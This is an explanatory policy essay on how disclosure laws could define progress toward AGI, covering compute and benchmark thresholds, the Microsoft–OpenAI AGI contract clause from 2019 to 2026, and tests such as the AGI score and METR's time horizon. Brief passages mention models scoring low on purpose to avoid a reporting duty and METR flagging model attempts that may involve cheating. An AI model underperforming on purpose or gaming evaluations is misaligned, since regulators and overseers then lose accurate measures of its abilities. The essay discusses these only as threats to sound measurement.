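# Defining Progress Toward AGI for Disclosure Law

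## What a law must settle before AGI can trigger disclosure

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several large companies explicitly aim to build it. Governments and business partners want to know how close those companies are, and a growing number of laws, contracts and bills would require AI developers to report when their systems become very capable. Each needs a condition that triggers this duty, and its drafters must choose that condition before anyone knows what the system will look like.

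Lawmakers cannot just borrow a definition of AGI, because existing definitions disagree. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, gave a US Senate subcommittee the company's definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, which defines AGI as AI that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". A system that worked on its own and outperformed humans at most paid work, but failed at a fair number of other cognitive tasks, would meet OpenAI's definition but not the other. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the same subcommittee that there is no agreed scientific method for determining how fast development is moving toward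 AGI (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). She also thought that policymakers did not need a perfect definition. That seems right for deciding whether to pay attention, but it is less reassuring for a company that faces a fine for failing to report.

### The parts of a disclosure duty

A disclosure duty has four parts. The trigger is the fact or measurement that creates the duty. The content is what the developer must then report. The recipient may be the public, a regulator or an outside evaluator bound by confidentiality. The permitted withholding is what the developer may leave out. Bommasani and colleagues divide incident reporting similarly, into the events, the information, the parties who report and the parties who receive the reports. For AI, withholding should be a separate part because the most informative facts about a developer's progress are often the ones its competitors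 most want.

Disclosures can be quite specific. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose asking developers how long their models run without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Under their proposal, developers would publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or to third parties under non-disclosure agreements. Toner similarly argued for independent auditors as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds other developers, whom most laws leave out, to the list of recipients, since they may be running into the same hazard.

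Trade secret law usually determines what a company may withhold. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), which the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 amended, covers nearly any form of business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), has three conditions: people in the relevant field do not generally know the information or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

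These tests are easy to meet. An unpublished training method passes, and arguably so does the fact that an unreleased model reached a certain score, since a rival could plan around it. But passing does not by itself excuse a company from reporting. The EU directive leaves intact any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities or the public for reasons of public interest. The U.S. Code's *§ 1833. Exceptions to prohibitions* exempts otherwise lawful government activity from the trade secret chapter, and protects individuals who tell an official in confidence about a suspected violation of law. A company can report a secret to a regulator in confidence without destroying it, as publication would, if the regulator keeps its files secure. Bommasani and colleagues add that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know.

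### Five kinds of trigger

The most literal trigger is a declaration that AGI exists. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had a clause that made commercial rights depend on such a declaration.

A test score is a more modest trigger. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions, and a law can specify a level of performance on them. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, did this in an early version. That version covered any model reasonably expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

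That number belongs to a third kind of trigger, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. Compute is a proxy, an easily counted substitute for what the drafters want to know. It is the most common way to identify "frontier models", the most capable models of their time.

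A law can also base its threshold on the developer's size. US banking law requires closer supervision of banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and some state AI laws use revenue in a similar way. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of generic size tests. A small company can build a very influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

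The last kind of trigger is an event or change inside the company. Under California's SB 53, developers must report certain safety incidents within 15 days and send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organization that developed it. Charnock and colleagues reject that restriction and count any model the company uses for privileged work such as AI research, even if customers can buy it too. Their definition looks better for tracking progress, because a company can sell a model and also use it to help train its successor.

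By early 2026, AI was doing much of the work inside the companies that build it. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated an average fourfold productivity gain from the Mythos Preview model, which the company used widely in-house during the later stages of its development. They also report that the best models may be close to saturating the benchmarks for this kind of work. Outsiders learn of such abilities late because a company can use a model well before selling it. Without the user reports, press coverage and independent research that follow a release, they depend on what the company chooses to disclose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether companies even assess internal systems as they assess released ones.

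### Covering too much and too little

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, uses two terms for the ways in which a legal definition misses its target. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases that, given the law's purpose, need no regulation, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Suppose a legislature wants reports on every model that can do most of an AI researcher's work, and four models exist (all invented):

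| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's yearly revenue | Can do the research work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a general assistant | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes |
| B, a video generator | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | No |
| C, a small model trained on A's answers | 4 × 10^25 | $30 million | Yes |
| D, a customer-service bot | 10^24 | $90 billion | No |

A compute threshold of 10^26 covers A and B, so it requires a needless report on B and misses C. A revenue threshold of $500 million is no better, because it requires a needless report on D and also misses C. If the law requires both thresholds to be met, it covers only A, which eliminates the needless reports but still misses C. If it requires either high compute or a high score on a test of research tasks, it covers A, B and C, and the report on B is still needless.

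When a law requires reporting, a needless report usually does less harm than a missed one. B's developer has to fill in a form, whereas nobody hears about C. However, Bommasani and colleagues warn that some reporting systems in other fields set their criteria so broadly that they risked losing important reports among unimportant ones.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written by the Institute for Law & AI soon after SB 1047 was vetoed, traces how the bill's definition of a covered model changed. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or with equivalent performance, so that it would still cover later models that needed less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance alternative and required that training also cost more than $100 million. The cost requirement made no difference in 2024,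 since any training run above 10^26 FLOP already cost more than that. But as computing got cheaper, the definition would have covered fewer and fewer large models, and only a new statute could have changed the cost figure.

The institute's broader point is that the more layers of proxies a definition relies on, the more easily it stops serving its purpose. Compute, for example, is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. This is a particular problem when people make a proxy their target, because it then stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law). A definition can refer directly to capabilities or risk instead, but capabilities are harder to measure than compute, and risk is harder still.

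*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also raises the option of defining the frontier by what regulators do not yet understand. US chemicals law works somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances and treats anything else as new. An AI model would likewise stop counting as frontier once regulators understood it well. But somebody would still have to decide which models are unfamiliar, so the law would still need either a proxy or an official with discretion.

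### Four tests of a usable definition

Schuett also says a legal definition should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. For AI thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues consider when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. By these criteria, a disclosure trigger should be decidable in advance, measurable by outsiders, hard to game and easy to update.

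With a compute threshold, a developer can know early whether a disclosure duty is likely to apply. The developer can estimate compute before a training run starts, while test results exist only after training and user numbers only after release. A duty to keep records of the training data is of little use if the developer learns only at release that it applied during training.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats compute as easy to measure, monitor and verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, found that the jurisdictions it compared all rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. An inspector with access to a data center could check these figures, but at present none does. Self-assessment failed under an earlier New York rule on AI, which Bommasani and colleagues mention. Each company decided for itself whether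 the rule covered it, and the result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies disclose nothing and outsiders cannot tell which are exempt and which are breaking the rule.

A developer can avoid a threshold without acting in bad faith. Model C above fell below the threshold because its developer found a more efficient way to train it. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by using more computation each time it runs (inference compute), and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no threshold regime that attaches a duty to this. Companies usually want their models to score high on tests, but one that wants to avoid a reporting duty has a reason to want a low score and can get one simply by not trying very hard.

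The standard warning about updating a legal definition comes from US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The rules defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the metric became useless, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. Verbal definitions can change quickly too. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) shows that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described an AI model in 2022 as a representation of a system's environment, and by 2024 as the component that produces the outputs.

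Amending a statute is slow, so drafters often leave the details to an agency, but agency rulemaking is slow too. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites agency estimates of between six months and more than four years for a new US federal rule. A federal regulation that names a technical standard must also name the version, so it does not update when the standard changes. A rule built on a benchmark would presumably have the same problem, and would still require the old test after the best models had reached its maximum score. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress would therefore do well to state that the agency may revise the definition, including both the metric and the threshold.

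### Defining AGI by its outcome

Some campaigners for a ban on AGI define it by the result they fear, as AI that could cause human extinction. This definition does not work as a legal trigger. A rule that takes effect only after extinction comes too late for anyone to enforce it. If the rule instead applies whenever AI could cause extinction, it depends on a forecast about which experts disagree, and the company with the best information for making that forecast has a strong incentive to conclude that its AI could not. A disclosure law has the same problem, perhaps more severely, because a report is meant to arrive while someone can still act on it.

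Schuett argues, about the term "AI", that vagueness comes in degrees and that leaving it to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Courts do apply vague standards all the time, but they refine them case by case after harm has occurred, which is tolerable for car accidents. Nuclear safeguards rely on measurement instead. Inspectors account for quantities of material, treating 8 kilograms of plutonium as the significant amount, and do not have to judge whether a weapon might end civilization. A similar threshold would be harder to set for AGI, because physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs and nobody knows the corresponding figure for AGI.

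Schuett doubts that anyone can define generality, the decisive feature of AGI, precisely enough for law, and suggests regulating capabilities that could lead to AGI. His example is recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This is easier to look for than generality, but his definition would also cover a chess program that improves by playing against itself. A drafter would still have to specify what the system improves, by how much, and with how little human help.

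## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2026, the terms of a multibillion-dollar contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial license to its technology. The license covered only what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft would have no right to AGI itself. This clause was meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use, according to the news site The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report.

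The contract became public only in May 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Saunders quoted to the Senate, except that the charter has "systems" in the plural. The difference could have mattered if, for example, twenty specialized systems together outperformed people at most paid work. They would fit the charter's definition, but Microsoft's lawyers could have argued that none of them was AGI under the contract.

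Other words in the definition are harder to interpret. "Most" could mean most jobs, most hours worked or most wages paid. Desk jobs tend to pay better than manual ones, so a system that could do every desk job might meet the definition if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by hours. The definition also leaves open whether the system must outperform the average worker or the best one, and whether it must be doing the work or only be able to do it.

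The companies dealt with this vagueness by naming someone to decide. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reports that OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Any system it judged to be AGI would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The technology writer M.G. Siegler writes that the board was to consult Microsoft first, and calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest because OpenAI would be ruling on its own obligations.

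Microsoft also had some influence over who sat on OpenAI's board, although it had no seat of its own. This mattered because the board could declare AGI, and Microsoft had the most to lose if it did. In November 2023 the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft, and he returned within days, with a new board. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, a partial record that Musk's side had selected. They include text messages in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, rejected candidates for the new board.

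### A test based on profit

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a second test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as added to the charter definition, so a system would have had to pass both.

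The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's structure. Since 2019 its for-profit arm had capped what investors could earn, with the rest going to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that year that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", according to GeekWire. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft was targeting a $92 billion return on its investments in planning documents from early 2023. So the $100 billion measured how much the investors were owed, which has little to do with intelligence. It was a reasonable contract term because it ensured that Microsoft would not lose the technology before the technology could pay it back.

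A profit test has some advantages. Auditors already check profits, and a developer cannot reach $100 billion by training a model on the test questions. However, the reported wording loses much of this benefit because it refers to the *ability* to generate profits, which somebody has to forecast. It also sets no period over which the system must earn the money. A product that made $5 billion a year in profit could generate $100 billion in twenty years, and many ordinary businesses make that much.

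In Schuett's terms, the test is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A popular video app could pass it without doing anyone's job. A system that could do every job would fail if its developer gave it away or used it only for in-house research. If three companies had equally good AGI and undercut each other's prices, each might earn too little for its system to pass.

A test based on profits already earned would also trigger disclosure far too late. When The Information published its report, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so it would probably not have accumulated $100 billion in profits before the 2030s.

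### The October 2025 revision

By 2025 both companies wanted to change the terms. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* summarizes a report that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Microsoft was in a strong position because, under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI needed its approval to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which can raise money normally but has a stated social purpose. A SoftBank-led financing round depended on completing that change by the end of the year.

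The companies announced a compromise on October 28, 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models developed after AGI, which removed most of the original threat. Several terms still depended on AGI, including Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue (OpenAI, 2025).

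Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's research until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The agreement defined research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", including models meant only for internal deployment or research. Model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models did not count as research, so Microsoft kept its rights to those regardless.

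This part of the contract is the closest to a disclosure duty. It gave Microsoft, an outside company, rights to OpenAI's most confidential methods while OpenAI's systems were less capable, but those rights would end once the panel confirmed that OpenAI had AGI. A disclosure law would presumably do the opposite and start an outsider's access at about that point.

The revision also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. The companies did not announce the thresholds or what would happen if Microsoft exceeded them. They needed a rule that would work before anyone had declared AGI, and they based it on compute, as many legislators have done.

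### Removal in April 2026

On February 27, 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. They did not say whether the profit test was part of that definition. On April 27, they amended the agreement again and removed the clause.

| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
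| Exclusivity of that license | Until AGI | Ended |
| Cloud services that may sell access to OpenAI's models | Only Microsoft's Azure, for most access by other companies' software, until AGI | Any, though products normally appear on Azure first |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
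| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both published the announcement, which never mentions AGI. It says only that the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The companies' stated reasons were simplicity, flexibility and certainty. Two dates and a sum of money replaced an event that they might have argued about for years.

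The immediate cause of the changes seems to have been OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft was concerned that this might breach the existing contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over a few weeks. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) points out that there is no longer a panel, or any formal obligation on OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI.

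### Who gained from an early or late declaration

The 2019 terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since it could then keep its best system for itself, while Microsoft stood to gain if the declaration came late or never. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computers, and a declaration that Microsoft considered false would have put both at risk. The power to declare AGI was therefore probably more useful to OpenAI as a threat in negotiations than as something to carry out. The profit test weakened that threat, because a company losing money would have struggled to argue that its systems could earn $100 billion.

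The October 2025 terms reduced what Microsoft could lose, but OpenAI still had a good reason to declare AGI early. The revenue share would end only when AGI was verified. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion and growing fast, so each percentage point of the share was worth over $200 million a year. Microsoft's rights to research methods gave OpenAI less reason to declare early as time passed, because they would expire after 2030 anyway.

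There were also incentives outside the contract. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI companies have enormous incentives to call some near-future system AGI, because they have promised it to investors and because being seen as the leader helps attract customers and staff.

The panel was a sensible answer to one of these problems, because OpenAI could no longer end its payments by announcing AGI without outsiders' agreement. But under the published terms, the panel only verified declarations that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI had built AGI and said nothing, neither Microsoft nor the panel had any announced way to start the process. That gap was tolerable in this contract because OpenAI would have had to keep making the payments while it stayed silent.

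The panel could not make the definition clearer either. Siegler wondered how experts would identify AGI when nobody else could, including the companies, and asked who would be on the panel. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how, when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while other people saw marginal improvements at best. With a definition this loose, whoever appointed the panel could have largely determined its verdict.

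### The same trigger in a statute

The contract released OpenAI from obligations if it declared AGI, whereas a disclosure statute would impose obligations on a developer that did so. Developers would therefore want to declare late, and the main problem would be companies that stay silent, which the October 2025 panel was not set up to detect. A similar panel under a statute could reject false claims of AGI, but hardly anyone would have a reason to make such claims to a regulator. The legislature would also need to let the regulator open inquiries itself and demand evidence, including evidence about unreleased models.

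Microsoft was also well placed to challenge a doubtful claim about AGI, because it had rights to OpenAI's technology, staff who understood it and billions of dollars at stake. A regulator usually has less money and less access. It might get some help from what the developer tells others, because a company that tells investors it has nearly reached AGI will find it awkward to tell the regulator that it is nowhere near.

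The vague definition would cause more trouble in a statute than it did in the contract. Microsoft and OpenAI never had to settle what "most economically valuable work" meant, because they could renegotiate, and did so twice in six months. A regulator that wanted to fine a developer for failing to report AGI would have to prove that the developer had it, so a court would have to decide what counts as AGI. The court in Musk's lawsuit could largely avoid that question because the case was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The Information reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors "this isn't a technical case".

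A statutory definition of AGI would be public from the start, whereas outsiders learned the details of the contract's definition from leaks and a lawsuit. It would also be harder to remove. Two chief executives ended the AGI clause in a few weeks because it had become inconvenient. A regulated company can lobby against a law but cannot end it that way. However, legislators would also be unable to fix a bad definition quickly.

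### Whether AGI has a date

All of these designs assume that a board, an accountant or a panel could identify when AGI arrives, which Kapoor and Narayanan deny. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect AI abilities to improve gradually, with no level of particular significance, and the economic effects to depend on how fast businesses and institutions adopt the technology, which they think takes decades.

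They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. Some definitions refer to a system's internal workings, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, but these workings are hard to observe. Others refer to behavior in controlled tests, but then developers build systems that beat the tests without necessarily being useful. (The scored definitions covered in the next section are of this kind.) The third kind, which includes the definition in OpenAI's charter, refers to the system's impact on the world.

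Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism of the charter definition is the most relevant to the contract. They argue that whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends on the world as much as on the system, so no laboratory test can settle it. They give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes running experiments on people. Society will not and should not let AI do that on a large scale by itself, so an AI system could not fully do the job however capable it was. People also move to new work as machines take over the old, which changes what counts as "most" work. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a system can be meaningfully called AGI only in retrospect, and if they are right, the panel would have had to guess or wait.

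They also make a stronger but less convincing claim, that a company's declaration of AGI would not be an "actionable event" and would have no implications for policymakers. A declaration matters if a contract or law attaches consequences to it, and this contract attached very large ones for six years. They also expect the effects to take decades, but that is a forecast, and a legislature might reasonably want reports in case it is wrong.

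The law often draws exact lines through gradual changes, which is the best reply to the claim that AGI has no date. People don't become mature overnight when they turn eighteen, and a driver with 0.08% alcohol in the blood, the limit in most US states, is barely more dangerous than one with 0.079%. These lines are still useful because people can tell which side of them they are on, and because a slightly wrong line is better than an argument about every case.

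This reply works for thresholds in general, but not quite for AGI. Age and blood alcohol are single quantities that anyone can measure with a birth certificate or a breath test. AGI involves many abilities that improve at different rates, so a legislature would have to decide how to combine them before setting a threshold, and people who agreed on every test result could still disagree about how to do that. A legislature can set a threshold for something narrower, or for a proxy such as compute, without claiming to have identified when AGI arrives.

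A misplaced threshold would also do much less harm in a disclosure law than in the Microsoft contract. If the panel had verified AGI a year too early, Microsoft would have lost a year of payments and its exclusive rights, whereas a reporting duty that starts too early only produces some unnecessary reports. Legislators can therefore set a low threshold and require regular reports above it, without anyone having to declare that AGI has arrived.

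Lawmakers still have to choose what the reports should cover. Despite their doubts about AGI, Kapoor and Narayanan want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, because they accept that they could be wrong about how far it can go. They note that definitions of AGI do not capture recursive self-improvement. A system could meet one of those definitions while being far from improving itself. A system could also start improving itself while still failing at much ordinary work, and a law that required reports only once AGI was reached would not cover it.

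## Measuring distance to AGI with tests: the AGI score and METR's time horizon

A legislature that wants to base such a threshold on a numerical test has two obvious candidates. The AGI score, which a large group of researchers published in October 2025, compares an AI system with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities. The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete.

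### Google DeepMind's levels

The AGI score had a forerunner at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separated two qualities that the term AGI combines. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. A chess program performs superbly but has almost no generality. For general systems, they proposed these levels:

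| Level | Standard on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, because these systems wrote short essays and simple code competently but did worse at most other things. They thought level 2 matched many existing definitions of AGI, while the one in OpenAI's charter was closer to level 4. If a law left "AGI" undefined, the term could therefore mean a system as good as the median skilled adult, or one as good as the top 1%.

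The levels suit a disclosure law in two ways. They depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a model a company kept for internal use would count. There are also several levels, so a legislature could require a little more disclosure at each. But Morris and colleagues did not provide a test. They wrote that classifying systems unambiguously would take a standardized set of tasks, which did not exist.

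### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and assigned points. It defines AGI as an AI that can at least match a well-educated adult's "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of their mental skills. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how results from different mental tests correlate. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

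The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. Each domain is divided into narrower abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 for induction and 1 for adapting to feedback.

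| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

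The total more than doubled between the two models, but neither got any points for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, although OpenAI had released several successors. A regulator that relied on the score would have to pay somebody to keep it current.

The assessor would also have to use a lot of judgment. The framework describes tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to issue their own estimates, and see this as a strength because assessors can use the best tests available at the time. In a dispute over a fine, though, the developer's expert and the regulator's expert could differ in good faith by several points. Even the published score for GPT-5 changed, from 58 points in the Center for AI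 Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* to 57 in the revised paper.

### How a total can miss a good researcher

Suppose a statute requires a report from any developer whose system scores 80. A system gets 95% in eight domains and nothing in the remaining two, so its total is:

8 × 9.5 + 2 × 0 = 76

The duty doesn't apply to this system, however well it does research. It might do research very well if its zeros are for long-term memory storage and auditory processing, since it could keep notes and work without sound. Even perfect marks in the other eight domains would only just bring its total to 80. A system that scored 8 points in every domain would trigger a report, though it might be mediocre at research.

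The weights make this worse, because planning is worth 1 point, the same as fluent use of a mouse pointer. The suggested test for mouse use is drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Weighting the ten domains equally is a reasonable way to reward breadth, but it does not reflect regulators' concerns.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead because a high score could hide a serious weakness. For example, a system could score 90 with nothing for long-term memory storage, and it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain as well. A regulator should probably worry more about a system that has a dangerous strength but only a middling total.

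The simplest ways to write the domain scores into law do not work well. If the law required a high score in every domain, a single weakness would exempt a system, and the duty to report would start even later than under a rule based on the total score. If a high score in any one domain were enough, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics would have triggered a report in 2025. A rule based on reasoning and mathematics together would target research ability better, although nobody has shown how well these scores predict whether a person or an AI system can do research.

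The paper distinguishes AGI from "Recursive AI", its name for AI that builds markedly better AI without human input, and allows that either could come first. A legislature that mainly wants warning of Recursive AI would do better to require tests of research ability than to wait for a high AGI score.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing efforts, including the AGI score, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Like the AGI score, it lists ten abilities, but its list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

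In their method, evaluators give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each ability, then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. For each ability, they report the percentage of people the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues do not combine these percentages into a total. They think even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten abilities would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do.

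The result depends heavily on which people the system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and Morris and colleagues (2023) use adults with the relevant skill. Most adults with a high school education cannot program, so a system could write code better than 80% of them but worse than 80% of programmers. That system would be well above the median by the Burnell standard and well below it by the Morris standard. A statute that referred only to "human-level" performance would leave the choice of comparison group to whoever ran the test.

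Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether tests should allow workarounds for a model's weaknesses. Developers often compensate for a lack of long-term memory by giving the model huge amounts of text at once, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate a model from the software around it and people will use the two together. They accept that when a system looks up historical dates, the test no longer measures its memory.

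For a disclosure law, testing the whole system seems right. If a system can run a research project with the help of notes and a search engine, the regulator should know that, even if the system's unaided memory is poor. But a developer can then change the result by adding a tool, without training a new model, so the law must specify when to test again.

DeepMind's framework was not ready for use in a statute when it came out. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests in other areas were public, so models might have seen the answers during training.

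### METR's time horizon

The time horizon covers a much narrower set of abilities than the AGI score, but METR has measured it for dozens of models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

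*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first measures how long tasks take people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

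The AI model gets the same instructions and tools for working on a computer. It makes six attempts at each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process and produce. Software flags attempts that may have involved cheating, and people check the flagged attempts. METR then fits a logistic curve that estimates the model's probability of success from the time the task takes a person. Success generally becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives those probabilities of success.

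A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. People often misread it as how long a model works alone, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

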